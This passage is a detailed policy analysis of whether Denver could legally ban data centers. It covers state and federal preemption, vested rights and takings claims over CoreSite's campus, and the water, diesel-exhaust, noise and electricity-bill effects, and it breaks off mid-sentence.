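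Each bill would have supplied part of the argument that defeated Longmont. The House bill's title called for the "facilitation of data center development", and the authority it would have created could have argued in court that local bans obstructed that goal. The Senate bill would have created detailed state rules, including some on location. A developer could then have argued, as the oil companies did, that a company that follows them should be able to build.

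A compromise bill that combined incentives with regulation would therefore pose the greatest risk to Denver's power to ban data centers, even if it never mentioned local bans. People who want both strict state standards and a Denver ban would need the bill to explicitly allow cities to adopt stricter rules than the state's, including bans.

### Whether a 2027 law could override a ban

The legislature could override a ban most directly by forbidding cities to exclude data centers. Denver would then have to persuade a court that the location of data centers is a purely local matter. It would probably lose, because Longmont also relied on its zoning power and the court still found the matter to be of both state and local concern. Denver would have a better factual argument than Longmont, since data centers do not draw on a pool of oil and gas that crosses city limits. But electricity supply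 and the spread of local restrictions would give the state a plausible interest.

Lawmakers could also pass a narrower law that requires cities to allow data centers in some industrial districts but lets them set noise limits and minimum distances from homes. Such a law would prevent a ban but leave Denver much of its power to restrict data centers.

Colorado has recently overridden city zoning to get more housing built. One 2024 law requires certain cities to allow denser housing near transit lines, and another forbids local parking requirements for apartment buildings, as Denver7 reported. Several home-rule cities sued over both laws in May 2025 (Colorado Municipal League, *Land use preemptions challenged*, 2025), asking the court to declare that the laws have no force in those cities (City of Greenwood Village, *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief*). If they win, Denver would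 have a much stronger defense against a state law requiring it to allow data centers.

The state can also put financial pressure on cities. Governor Jared Polis signed an order in 2025 that threatened to withhold state grants from cities that did not comply with the housing laws. *Colo. Can't Deny Grants Based On Housing Laws, Suit Says* (Beck, 2026) reports that two cities have since sued over grants they say they lost. A future governor could try something similar with data centers, but the legislature would first have to pass a data center law that cities had to follow.

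An override in 2027 is possible but does not look likely. The industry could not get even a tax exemption out of committee in 2026, and a law forcing cities to accept data centers would probably meet more opposition. CRES says some people now doubt the industry will seek incentives again in 2027. CRES's own proposals for that session would set minimum standards and encourage local moratoria until those standards passed.

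Denver's power to ban data centers could also depend on the next governor. Phil Weiser, the Democratic nominee, opposes a statewide ban. Axios described him in August as heavily favored to win in November. He supports more disclosure of energy and water use, protections for utility customers and a requirement that developers help add clean energy to the grid. These positions don't commit him to overriding a city's ban, but a law based on them could create state rules that a developer would cite against Denver.

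Colorado's regular legislative sessions start in January and last up to 120 days, so the 2027 session should end shortly before Denver's moratorium does. The city could wait to see what the state does before voting on permanent rules. But the legislature could still override a ban in a later session, even if the ban was lawful when the council passed it.

### Federal law

Congress could also override a ban. It limited local zoning in the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which stops cities from prohibiting wireless phone service but leaves them considerable control over where towers go. A similar law for data centers would invalidate a citywide ban but let Denver regulate individual sites.

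President Donald Trump's executive orders have been more limited. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centers and to make federal land available for them. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a proposal that Congress preempt many of them. Under that order, the proposal should leave alone state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. Neither order overrides city zoning, and a president cannot rewrite a zoning code by executive order.

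The Trump administration told a federal court that federal law preempts Colorado's and Denver's limits on greenhouse gas emissions from buildings, according to Law360's *DOJ Says Fed Law Preempt Colo., Denver Efficiency Mandates*. In another case, a federal judge in August rejected an industry-led challenge to Denver's restrictions on gas appliances in certain new buildings, as Farah (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks effort to repeal Colorado gas appliance restrictions*. Neither case involved data centers. To argue that federal law preempts a ban, a developer would need a federal law that covers where data centers can be built.

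## What landowners and developers could claim against a ban

Even if Denver has the power to pass a ban, it might not be able to enforce it against every property, and it might have to compensate some owners. Much depends on how far a project has progressed. CoreSite's first building has its permits and is nearly finished, but the two other buildings planned for its campus have no permits. Elsewhere in the city, an owner may have only bought industrial land in the hope of building a data center there.

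The law protects CoreSite's first building well and the hopeful landowner hardly at all. The two unbuilt buildings are the uncertain case.

### How an owner gets a vested right

A vested right is a legally protected right to finish a project under the rules in force when the city approved it. Colorado passed a vested rights statute in 1987 because local rules could change before a developer started building, according to *Changes to Colorado's Vested Property Rights Law*.

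Under section 24-68-103 of the Colorado Revised Statutes, the right begins when a local government approves a "site specific development plan" after public notice and a hearing. Section 24-68-102 defines this as a plan that describes, with reasonable certainty, the type and intensity of use on a particular parcel. The definition excludes final construction drawings, and each city largely decides which of its approvals count. Zoning alone never creates the right, so an owner cannot claim it just because the code allowed data centers in the property's district.

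The right lasts three years under section 24-68-104. A city can agree to a longer period for a large or phased project, but the council has to pass the agreement as legislation and voters can challenge it in a referendum.

During those years the city cannot block or delay the project with new zoning or a moratorium. *Subsequent regulation prohibited* (2016), the relevant section of the statute, makes three exceptions:

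- The owner consents.
- The city discovers a serious hazard on or near the site that nobody could reasonably have found before the approval.
- The city pays the owner's costs since the approval, with interest. These include site preparation and professional fees but not any loss in the property's value.

The legislature declared vested rights a matter of statewide concern. One Colorado city's code, *Vested Property Rights*, calls that declaration "in error". Denver could argue the same, but it would be asking a court to set aside the vested rights statute, which expressly covers home-rule cities like it.

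Section 24-68-106 lets courts find that owners who do not meet the statute's terms still have a vested right under common law, or judge-made law. Colorado courts generally protect an owner who gets a valid building permit and then spends substantial money in reliance on it, and they do not require a public hearing.

### CoreSite's first building

The lack of a public hearing weakens CoreSite's claim under the statute and may have left the company without statutory protection. The statute calls for a hearing, but city planners approved the building as a use by right without one, which residents resent. CoreSite's own community meetings probably do not count, because the city did not hold them.

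The common-law claim is much stronger. CoreSite has its permits, and its partner Stonepeak put the building's cost at more than $250 million, so few developers could show greater reliance on a city's approval.

Once CoreSite's data center opens, it will also be protected as a nonconforming use, an existing lawful use that a later rule would no longer allow. The use generally has to exist on the date the new rule takes effect. CoreSite expects to open in late 2026, well before the moratorium ends. If the data center opened after a ban took effect, the company would have to rely on its vested right instead.

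A presentation by Denver's then zoning administrator and three colleagues describes the usual terms in Colorado for existing uses that a new zoning rule no longer allows (Axelrad, Ricehill and colleagues, *Conforming & Nonconforming Uses, Structures & Lots*, 2023). The owner and anyone who later buys the property can continue the use as it was when the rule changed. The owner usually cannot enlarge or substantially change the use, and may be unable to rebuild after a fire. Abandoning the use or leaving the building vacant for too long can end the right to continue.

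Expanding a nonconforming use can also end it. Denver's Board of Adjustment terminated Fire House Car Wash's nonconforming use because the business had expanded, and the dispute reached the Colorado Court of Appeals in 2001. Cities generally measure expansion by floor area, according to *Reevaluating Non Conformities* (Donovan, 2023). CoreSite could therefore probably still fill its first building with servers under a ban.

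The city's best argument for closing the data center would be that Colorado courts disfavor nonconforming uses. The Colorado Supreme Court has allowed a city to end one after a reasonable period, according to *Nonconforming Uses, Structures, and Lots*. Planners call this period amortization, and it gives the owner time to recover the investment. A 1950s code that Axelrad and colleagues reproduce gave commercial and industrial uses three years, but only on land without a building assessed at more than $300. A new $250 million data center would need far longer, so amortization would do little for the people living next to it now.

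Opponents could also argue that CoreSite's building was never a lawful data center because planners approved it as a kind of warehouse. This argument is weak because any mistake in the classification was the city's, and CoreSite relied on that classification when it spent its money.

If the council passed a ban, it could remove most of this uncertainty by declaring the city's existing data centers lawful. It did something similar in 2008 for older duplexes and apartment buildings in districts that allow only single-family houses. Their owners can now demolish and rebuild them but cannot add homes. Neighbors who want CoreSite's data center to close would probably object to giving it the same protection.

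### Which new rules could apply to the first building

Council member Darrell Watson claims that the new rules will bind the CoreSite building, which is true of most rules on how a data center operates but not of a ban on data centers.

A citywide noise limit is the easiest rule for the city to defend. Even a vested right under the statute does not exempt an owner from rules that apply to all property, such as fire and electrical codes. CoreSite must already follow operating rules, including those in an air permit for its 14 diesel generators (*Construction Permit*, 2025).

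A rule that applied only to data centers, such as a limit on the hours for testing generators, would be a little harder to enforce. If CoreSite had a vested right under the statute, it could argue that the rule was not general and that the city had to wait until the right expired or pay compensation. The company probably lacks that right, so the city should win if the rule is reasonable and addresses a real harm. Denver could improve its chances by applying the rule to all large generators.

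Rules about the building itself, such as a greater distance from homes, would mostly affect future construction. Since 2010, Denver has classed many older buildings that break newer height or setback standards as "compliant", which lets their owners alter or expand them without meeting every current standard.

CoreSite could also argue that a regulation amounts to a ban, for example because no data center could meet a new noise limit. The city's best reply would be evidence that other data centers meet the limit at an affordable cost.

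Alfonso Espino of the GES Coalition told Denver7 that the working group could start with recommendations "to confront this data center". Operating rules are the practical way to do that.

### CoreSite's two unbuilt buildings

The city starts with the advantage. The two buildings have no permits, so CoreSite cannot claim to have relied on any. The conceptual approval that CoreSite announced in 2023 for the whole campus probably did not create a vested right, because the city would have had to approve a specific plan after a hearing.

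CoreSite's best argument would depend on its site development plan. If the approved plan covers all three buildings, CoreSite could argue that Denver has already accepted the campus and that only permits remain. A recent zoning code change would help. On May 4, 2026, two weeks before the moratorium vote, the council gave every site development plan approved by the end of 2025 three more years to obtain building permits, according to the City of Denver's *Text Amendments* page. Those plans now have five and a half years instead of 30 months.

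Denver could reply that the extension was meant to help projects delayed by the market, and that it only keeps a plan from expiring and does not guarantee that the zoning will stay the same. In Boulder, by contrast, some approvals are valid for three years regardless of later zoning changes, even if the owner has not requested vested rights, according to the City of Boulder's *Vested Rights Options and Waiver*. CoreSite would want a court to read Denver's extension in the same way.

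CoreSite could also point to money it has already spent on the later buildings. Its campus plans include an on-site substation, which steps down high-voltage power from the grid. If the company built the substation for 60 MW and can use only 18 MW, much of that money would be wasted. But courts usually look for spending that followed a permit, and an owner who builds extra capacity before getting one takes a risk.

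A vested right would block a moratorium as well as a ban, so if CoreSite thought it had one, it would already have had reason to object. It does not appear to have objected, but that is weak evidence that the company doubts its claim, since it may prefer to influence the new rules before considering a lawsuit.

### When a restriction becomes a taking

An owner without a vested right can still claim a regulatory taking, which is a restriction on property so severe that the government must pay the owner for it. The usual remedy is money, so a successful claim could make a ban expensive without overturning it. Most of the law on these claims comes from three US Supreme Court decisions.

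*Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) concerned two beachfront lots that David Lucas bought for $975,000 before the state barred him from building homes on them. A trial court found that the ban had made the lots worthless. The Supreme Court held that a rule that removes all economically beneficial use of land is a taking, unless existing property or nuisance law already prohibited the use.

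A ban on data centers would almost never do that in Denver. The industrial district where CoreSite is building also allows warehouses, and landowners there could still build or lease them. Planners treated CoreSite's data center as a form of storage, which shows how similar the two uses are.

Most owners would therefore have to rely on the balancing test from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). New York had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Supreme Court considered the economic impact on the owner, the interference with its investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. It found no taking, partly because the owner could keep earning money from the terminal. It also cited earlier cases in which owners had lost 75 and 87.5 percent of their property's value and received no compensation.

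Colorado law is no easier for owners. In *Animas Valley Sand & Gravel v. Board of County Commissioners* (2001), the Colorado Supreme Court said the balancing test could help the rare owner whose land keeps only slightly more than minimal value.

CoreSite paid $33.15 million, or about $56 per square foot, for its 13.6 acres in December 2022, according to the *CoreSite* entry in Baxtel, an industry directory. If a ban cut the value of the unbuilt land to $28 per square foot, CoreSite would lose half of that land's value, a large loss but well below those in the cases that *Penn Central* cited.

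Courts also look at the owner's property as a whole. If they counted the entire campus, the value of a working data center would make the proportional loss smaller still. CoreSite might avoid this because its joint venture with Stonepeak was for the first building, so the land under the other two may have a different owner. A court that judged the unbuilt land separately would find a greater proportional loss, though the land could still be used for a warehouse.

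An owner would have a stronger case if city officials had promised in writing that a project could go ahead, if the site's shape or contamination ruled out other profitable uses, or if the city had singled the owner out. CoreSite has some evidence that it was singled out, because its two buildings were the only known project that the moratorium could stop and the council president publicly apologized for not stopping the first. Denver would answer that a ban applies to every owner in the city.

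The third decision, *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), concerns a planning agency's 32-month halt to most building around Lake Tahoe. Landowners argued that the halt was automatically a taking because they could not use their land while it lasted. The Supreme Court disagreed because the land would recover value when the halt ended, and said courts should apply the *Penn Central* test instead. It also suggested that halts of more than a year may deserve special skepticism.

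Denver's one-year moratorium is within that mark, but an extension would exceed it. Even a longer moratorium would be hard to call a taking if owners could still build warehouses. The Colorado Supreme Court said in *Droste*, as quoted in *Regulatory Takings*, that a moratorium's "length and conditions" remain subject to the protection against uncompensated takings.

### Land bought in the hope of a data center

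An owner with no approved plan has the weakest claim. Among these owners, the strongest case would belong to someone who bought industrial land after planners approved CoreSite's building and before Johnston announced the moratorium plan in February 2026. This buyer could reasonably have expected the city to treat another data center the same way and may have paid more for the land as a result.

The city would reply that zoning can change and that the buyer took that risk. A federal appeals court sided with the county in a similar dispute, *Jordan-Arapahoe v. Board of County Commissioners* (2011). A landowner in neighboring Arapahoe County had planned a car dealership, which the zoning allowed until the county changed it. The court held that the owner had no vested right to the old zoning.

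Filing an application can strengthen an owner's legal position. Pueblo's rules under the state statute require the city to review a pending application under the regulations in force when the owner filed it, with an exception for health and safety (Pueblo City Zoning Code, *Vested Property Rights*). Denver has accepted no data center applications since May, so an owner cannot gain this advantage now.

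### Colorado's law on regulatory impairment

A separate Colorado law on the regulatory impairment of property rights applies more readily to a limit on data centers than to a ban, because it restricts the conditions that a city attaches to a land-use approval. Under *Conditions on land-use approvals* (2026), a city's individual demand for land or money must have a close connection to a legitimate local interest and be roughly proportional to the project's impact.

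If Denver allowed a data center only after its owner had negotiated a payment to a neighborhood fund, for example, the owner could use this law. Under section 29-20-204, the owner has 30 days to notify the city, the city has 30 days to respond, and the owner then has 60 days to go to court. A judge can order the city to reduce the demand, and the owner can keep building in the meantime.

Because a ban does not approve any project, it does not attach conditions to one. An owner would have to bring an ordinary takings claim, which the law expressly leaves available.

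### Lawsuits so far

No one appears to have sued or publicly threatened to sue over Denver's moratorium. Law360's *Developers Allege Data Center Bans Defy Due Process* describes federal lawsuits elsewhere by companies that say local moratoria expressly target them.

The lawsuit most similar to one CoreSite could bring over its unbuilt buildings is in Chatham County, North Carolina. ECO TIP West says a one-year moratorium unlawfully blocks its 750 MW project on land zoned for heavy industry. It claims vested rights and an $11 million investment, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). In Eagan, Minnesota, a data center owner argues that the city had no authority to pass its moratorium and seeks $50,000 in damages, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026).

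In Hill County, Texas, a company that had only the right to buy 800 acres sought $100 million, saying a moratorium had made that right worthless, according to K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026). The county repealed the moratorium in June and adopted new approval procedures, according to the firm's *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). The repeal is a poor guide to what a Colorado court would do, because Texas counties have much less power over land use than Denver has. But it shows that a large claim can lead a local government to change course before a judge rules on the claim's merits.

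In Tennessee, a federal judge dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium, partly because the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it had (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The judge left the company free to try again.

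## Water use, air pollution and noise near the buildings

The local case for a ban rests on three claims. The first is that data centers seriously harm the people who live near them. This claim is weak for water, stronger for diesel exhaust during a long power cut, and hard to settle for noise because so few people have measured it properly. The second is that the harm falls on neighborhoods that already have too much pollution, and the evidence for this is good, at least around CoreSite's campus. The third, that no rule short of a ban can prevent the harm, is the weakest, since other cities already have rules that address much of it.

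*Data Center Impacts on Public Health and Environment* (Vilonen, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing Colorado has to an official review. Nonpartisan legislative staff wrote the memo for Senator Cathy Kipp, a sponsor of the failed Senate bill on data centers. They summarized published research, government reports and news coverage but took no measurements of their own. They named air pollution, noise and the use of drinking water as the main public health concerns, and said that researchers still know too little about long-term health in communities with data centers.

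The memo is a useful guide to the research, but its figures need checking. It reports that US data centers consumed 66 billion liters of water in 2023, which it converts to more than 500,000 acre-feet. The correct conversion is about 53,500 acre-feet, roughly a tenth as much.

### The existing burden in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea

CoreSite is building among highways, an oil refinery, a gas-fired power station and former smelter land. Smelting contamination alone covers 4.5 square miles, according to a GES Coalition petition quoted in The Colorado Sun. Candi CdeBaca, a former council member, told the February neighborhood meeting that the area was "the most polluted zip code in America". That ranking depends on which pollutants are counted, but state regulators accept the general point. CoreSite's July 2025 air permit, the *Construction Permit*, places the site in a "Cumulatively Impacted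 Community" and in a region with a history of failing federal ozone standards.

Those two designations did little to change the equipment CoreSite had to install. Each requires "reasonably available" pollution controls, and the state decided that generators meeting the federal standard for emergency engines met this requirement. CoreSite had to meet that standard anyway. Residents who say ordinary permitting ignores the pollution they already breathe can cite this decision.

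The city also allowed CoreSite's data center and a senior housing project to be built near each other, without requiring any distance between them. In *Community Questions*, its written answers to residents, CoreSite says it got its city permit a year before the housing project got one. If so, the company did not choose to build beside older residents.

### Evaporative and closed-loop cooling

A data center removes heat in two stages. Inside the building, air or a sealed loop of liquid carries heat away from the servers and consumes almost no water. The building then releases that heat outdoors, and the method it uses largely determines how much water it needs.

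In an evaporative system, warm water flows through a cooling tower while fans blow air across it. Some of the water evaporates and takes heat with it, so the operator has to keep adding water. In a dry system, the water or coolant stays inside pipes while fans blow air over them, as in a car radiator.

People often call the dry system "closed-loop", but a data center with a closed loop at its servers can still evaporate large amounts of water in cooling towers on the roof. A rule requiring closed-loop cooling would need to specify which stage must be closed.

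Dry cooling saves water but uses more electricity, especially on hot days. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a group of planned data centers in Louisiana where evaporative cooling would cut electricity demand during the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling. If Denver banned evaporative cooling, it would therefore shift part of the burden from the water system to the power grid.

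CoreSite chose evaporative cooling for the first building. It says in its sales material that the design has water-cooled chillers and cooling towers, along with equipment that lets the towers do more of the cooling in cold weather. That equipment saves electricity but not water. CoreSite says it tailors cooling to local resources and usually prefers water because it is more efficient.

### How much water CoreSite would use

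CoreSite says the first building could use up to 230,000 gallons of water a day at full load. On average, its data centers use about half the power and water they are designed for, and CoreSite expects this one to average 115,000 gallons a day. The often-quoted figure of 805,000 gallons is for all three buildings at full load. CoreSite does not expect to build the other two before 2030, although it says its approved site development plan covers them.

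The table compares these figures with the 200 gallons a day that a single-family house uses, according to The Colorado Sun, and the 150 million gallons a day that all of Denver Water's customers used in early October 2026.

| CoreSite campus | Gallons a day | Equivalent number of houses | Share of Denver Water's October demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First building, expected average | 115,000 | 575 | 0.08% |
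| First building, full load | 230,000 | 1,150 | 0.15% |
| Three buildings, full load | 805,000 | 4,025 | 0.54% |

None of these figures is a legal limit or a meter reading. CoreSite does not appear to have published metered water use for the building. Cole reports in *As Drought Deepens, Colorado Still Has No Rules* that Denver Water, the city's utility, gives each large new customer a water budget and charges a penalty for exceeding it, but the customer can keep drawing water.

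Todd Hartman, a Denver Water spokesperson, told Cole that the first building on CoreSite's campus would use about 235,000 gallons of water a day, while other data centers in the utility's service area use roughly 10,000 each. If each of the 46 data centers operating in the city uses about 10,000 gallons a day, CoreSite's full campus could use more water than all of them together.

Comparisons with houses also understate the campus's effect on the water supply, because most of the water that people use indoors goes down a drain and returns to rivers after treatment. CoreSite says about 75 percent of its cooling water evaporates. Hartman, asked what share would evaporate at CoreSite, said, "We don't know." Han and colleagues estimate that about 75 percent of the water used by US data centers evaporates, compared with about 12 percent for other users of public water systems.

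Even so, the campus would have little effect on the city's supply. The whole data center industry uses less than 1 percent of Denver Water's supply. CoreSite points out that a proposed soft drink plant near the airport would have used 3.4 million gallons a day, more than four times the maximum for its entire campus. Will Toor, director of the Colorado Energy Office, cites a projection that data centers across the state could be using about 6,000 acre-feet a year for cooling in ten years. That would be about 0.1 percent of the water Colorado consumes, according to *Tapped*, a Denver Gazette series on the region's water.

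Data centers can account for a much larger share of water use in small cities. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google's data centers accounted for nearly 40 percent of the city's water consumption in 2025, according to *Thirst for Data* (2026), a University of Colorado report. Denver Water serves 1.5 million people, so a similar campus would use a far smaller share of the water there.

#### The 2026 drought

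The drought makes the fairness of CoreSite's water use a bigger issue than its volume. The Platte Canyon Water and Sanitation District reports that the rivers that supply Denver Water carried 22 percent of their normal flow from April through July, the lowest in 110 years of records. Reservoirs were 66 percent full on October 19, versus an average of 89 percent for that time of year, according to the Cherry Creek Valley Water District (2026).

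Denver Water asked customers to cut their use by 20 percent, raised prices and banned lawn watering from October 1, with household fines starting at $500. Someone with a dead lawn would understandably object to a new data center that evaporates drinking water and can exceed its water budget by paying a penalty.

A data center ban would save little water compared with the lawn ban. Denver Water (2026) reported that average use fell by about 50 million gallons a day in the first days of October. That is more than 200 times what CoreSite's first building would use at full load.

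#### Rules that would save the water

Denver Water's only rule specifically for cooling water requires data centers to recycle it at least once before discharging it. A stricter rule could have kept CoreSite off the drinking water supply. Hartman said the company could have connected to the utility's recycled water system but "elected not to cover the infrastructure costs". Recycled water comes mostly from treated wastewater and may be more plentiful in drought years, according to Denver Water's *Board Resolution (#002-2026) for Stage 1 Drought Declaration* (2026).

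Phoenix requires customers that use more than 500,000 gallons of water a day to offset 30 percent of that use with recycled or conserved water. CoreSite's first building would use far too little water for that rule to apply. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, proposes a threshold of 100,000 gallons and an offset of at least half, which would cover the building.

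Neighboring Aurora has gone further. Its city council banned evaporative cooling at future data centers in September, and its water utility had already refused new data centers that depended on it, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). The large QTS campus under construction there uses another cooling method, so the restriction has not kept data centers out.

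If Denver copied Aurora, the main argument about water would be settled. New data centers would still need some water for humidity control and ordinary plumbing, and they would still have higher electricity use.

Denver could also make operators report their water use, including on the day they use the most. Han and colleagues found that a data center's peak water use is often six times its daily average, so an annual total may not show the strain on local pipes during a heat wave. The failed Senate bill would have required annual reports only from new data centers that draw more than 30 MW, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, so CoreSite's first building would have been exempt.

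### Why data centers keep diesel generators

Customers pay a data center to keep their computers running when the grid fails. Batteries take over immediately, but they usually last only long enough for the generators to start. CoreSite's first building can store enough diesel for 24 hours. A building that draws 20 MW would need 480 megawatt-hours of battery storage to run for that long.

Operators also have to run generators when there is no outage, to test them. By June 2026, CoreSite had installed six of the 14 generators planned for the first building, according to its *DE3 Construction Update* (2026). The company says the generators at its other sites run for as few as ten hours a year on average.

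Diesel exhaust contains fine particles and nitrogen oxides (NOx). Both irritate the lungs, and NOx also helps form ozone. CoreSite describes its effect on air quality as "very minimal" and compares its data centers to large office buildings with less traffic. The comparison is fair for traffic, but CoreSite has 14 engines of 5,040 horsepower each, and few office buildings have anything similar.

#### What the air permit allows

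The permit limits the 14 engines to a combined 24.9 tons of NOx a year. It allows each engine to run for up to 500 hours, but it also limits all 14 to a combined 181,679 gallons of fuel a year, which they would burn in about 54 hours at full power.

Testing has tighter limits. CoreSite may test only two engines at a time, between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., and each engine for no more than 25 hours a year. The federal rule for emergency engines allows 100 hours.

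The permit also gives the formula for calculating emissions:

pounds of NOx = gallons burned per hour × hours × pounds of NOx per gallon

At full power, each engine burns 241.8 gallons an hour and emits 0.2741 pounds of NOx per gallon. If all 14 ran at that rate for ten hours in a year, they would emit about 4.6 tons, less than a fifth of the annual limit. That estimate is probably high for a year of routine testing, since some tests are brief and put no load on the engine.

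A long blackout would be worse. The engines can produce more than twice the power the building needs, so each would probably run at around half power. At that level, they would emit about 3.7 tons of NOx in 24 hours. The annual total would still be well within the permit, but the neighborhood would get most of a year's generator exhaust in one day.

The permit sets no annual limit in tons for fine particles. Under the federal engine standard, each generator could emit about one kilogram an hour at full power.

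Morey Wolfson, the energy analyst who spoke at the February meeting, warned that data centers might turn to their diesel generators during heat emergencies. The Environmental Protection Agency made this easier in 2025, when it determined that backup generators could run for up to 50 hours a year under a financial arrangement with another entity, even without an emergency, according to Vilonen and colleagues. CoreSite's state permit does not allow this. The company could run its generators in a heat wave if the building lost power, but it would need to notify the state and meet a much stricter engine standard to run them just to relieve the grid.

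#### National estimates and local exposure

The most alarming health figures in the legislative memo come from a model by researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech. They estimated that pollution linked to US data centers could cause about 1,300 premature deaths and 600,000 cases of asthma symptoms. The model covers emissions over the whole life cycle of data centers and computing, including pollution far from the buildings. Its results are a reason to use cleaner power, but they can't be used to estimate how much a set of backup generators harms people living next door.

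To study how the data center affects residents' health, researchers would need to measure air quality in Elyria-Swansea before it opens and during generator tests and outages. The permit required CoreSite to model pollution around the site and fence off an area from the public, but that modeling was not a study of residents' health.

#### Cleaner generators

Denver could require new data centers to install selective catalytic reduction, which passes diesel exhaust over a catalyst that converts most NOx into nitrogen and water. This appears feasible in Colorado, since a notice from the Colorado Department of Public Health and Environment (2026) describes a site where 15 of 19 diesel engines would have such controls. The equipment works poorly until the exhaust is hot, so it would reduce pollution more during a long outage than during a brief test.

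The city could also require more distance between generators and homes. Aurora, Illinois, requires 1,500 feet at new data centers, as CBS News' *Aurora City Council approves proposed restrictions for new data centers* reports. Even with both rules in place, people nearby would still breathe some diesel exhaust, mainly during blackouts.

### Where the noise comes from

Cooling fans make most of the everyday noise at a data center. Generators are louder but run rarely. Transformers hum at about 120 hertz (Hz), twice the frequency of the US power grid, and fans produce a tone that depends on their design:

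frequency in Hz = number of blades × revolutions per minute ÷ 60

A six-bladed fan turning 1,180 times a minute hums at 118 Hz. Acoustics consultants found that tone in broadcast audio of a North Dakota data center and used it to infer the probable type of fan, according to Bray and Dominici (2026), in *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers*.

Low hums are difficult to regulate because the usual unit, the A-weighted decibel or dB(A), gives less weight to low frequencies. Low hums also travel farther than high-pitched sounds, and they bend around barriers and pass through walls more easily. A data center can therefore comply with a dB(A) limit while nearby residents hear a constant drone in their bedrooms.

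### What people have measured

Bray and Dominici, both at Harvard, searched for every published noise level at a named hyperscale or similar data center. Readings ranged from 39 to more than 70 dB(A), but they came from different distances and often from uncalibrated consumer meters. They found no peer-reviewed study measuring noise at a named US hyperscale data center and no epidemiological study of people living near one. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) also describes the evidence as limited and mostly site-specific.

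One of the better-documented US cases of data center noise is an Amazon site beside the Great Oak subdivision in Prince William County, Virginia, where readings reached 65 dB(A) at night. Amazon replaced fans, which residents estimated cost about $30 million. The noise fell by roughly 10 decibels, to between 48 and 55 dB(A), which most people would hear as about half as loud. But low-frequency tones remained, and the county has moved toward limits that give them more weight.

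The World Health Organization recommends keeping average annual outdoor noise at night below 40 dB(A). *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026) cautions that this guideline is based largely on intermittent noise such as aircraft, so it may be too strict for a steady sound and too lenient for a low-frequency one. Colorado's noise statute generally limits noise in residential areas to 55 dB(A) by day and 50 dB(A) at night, and cities can set stricter limits. Under the state limits, the quieter Amazon site could pass during the day and fail at night.

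The legislative memo relies on a much weaker study, Ngata and colleagues' *The Cloud Next Door* (2025). It reports afternoon noise of 28.0 decibels in Virginia neighborhoods 200 feet from data centers and 22.3 decibels two miles away. *Data Centers: The Error of Generalizing Environmental and Socioeconomic Impacts* (2026) objects that two readings without a documented protocol cannot characterize noise even in the area studied. The readings are also implausibly low, since few suburbs are that quiet in the afternoon. Both are below the 30 dB(A) maximum that the World Health Organization recommends inside a bedroom at night.

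None of these readings predicts what people near CoreSite will hear. Its first building is smaller than the hyperscale sites in Virginia, but it has five cooling towers and is close to homes. The city could commission calibrated noise measurements before the building fills with servers and again afterward, which would give Denver better evidence than most places have.

#### Noise rules that would address the hum

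A better noise rule would limit low-frequency sound and penalize steady tones, in addition to setting an overall dB(A) limit. It could also require proof of compliance before a data center opens. Aurora, Illinois, requires a sound study and verifies the result before issuing a final occupancy permit, according to the city's *New Data Center and Warehouse Regulations*.

Operators often question the measurements behind complaints. The owner of the North Dakota data center, for example, dismissed residents' readings as uncalibrated. Requiring tests with approved instruments would remove that objection and protect operators from unfounded complaints.

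Noise could get worse as a data center adds equipment, so one test on opening day would not be enough. A rule that saves water could also add fan noise unless the city limited the noise too, because dry cooling generally has to move more air than evaporative cooling. Cooling chips directly with liquid would reduce this noise, but most such designs still need some outdoor fans.

### Whether rules could do the work of a ban

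Supporters of a ban can reasonably doubt that officials would enforce all of this. New Jersey fined a data center $1.1 million in September after a drone revealed 62 gas generators without permits (Hale, *New Jersey hits data center with 'record' $1.1m fine*, 2026). Closer to Denver, Colorado officials allege that QTS started work on two more data centers and 98 diesel generators without approval (The Denver Focal, *State Regulators Allege QTS Aurora Data Center Built Without Required Air Permits*, 2026).

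A ban is much easier to enforce than limits on generator hours, water use or a low hum at night, because a company cannot build an 18 MW data center unnoticed. To enforce those limits, the city would need meters, inspectors and penalties large enough to deter a company that can spend $250 million on a building.

Some limits are also hard to agree on. Aurora's council approved its ban on evaporative cooling but remained divided over how far data centers should be from homes. If Denver's council deadlocked in the same way, residents could get good water rules but little protection from noise.

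A ban on data centers would not prevent other pollution on the land where they might have been built. CoreSite's land used to have a concrete plant, and its industrial zoning still allows warehouses, which can bring diesel trucks every day. Depending on the number of trucks, a well-regulated data center might be less harmful to nearby residents than a warehouse. Residents who want less pollution overall would also need limits on other industrial uses.

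The existing pollution in Globeville and Elyria-Swansea is a good reason to keep large data centers out of those neighborhoods. A citywide ban could also stop a company from filling one floor of a downtown office tower with servers, and the pollution is a much weaker reason to do that.

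## Electricity demand and household bills

If data centers raised electricity bills, customers in every Denver neighborhood would have a reason to support a ban, because they all pay for the same grid. That grid belongs to Xcel Energy and extends far beyond Denver, so a ban could protect the city's households only by reducing demand on Xcel's whole Colorado system. The one project a ban is known to block is small compared with the growth in demand Xcel expects.

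### How a data center changes other customers' bills

Xcel has a monopoly in its territory, so the Colorado Public Utilities Commission (PUC) decides how much money the company can collect from its customers. A new data center affects everyone else's bills in four steps:

1. The data center adds demand. Xcel may have plenty of spare capacity on a mild night but none on a hot summer evening.
2. If the existing plants and lines are not enough, Xcel builds more. Customers repay the cost over decades, plus a return for investors.
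3. The data center pays its own bill. Part of that money goes toward costs Xcel would have anyway, such as existing power lines.
4. The PUC divides the total cost among households, businesses and large industrial customers.

The effect on other customers as a group is the difference between two amounts:

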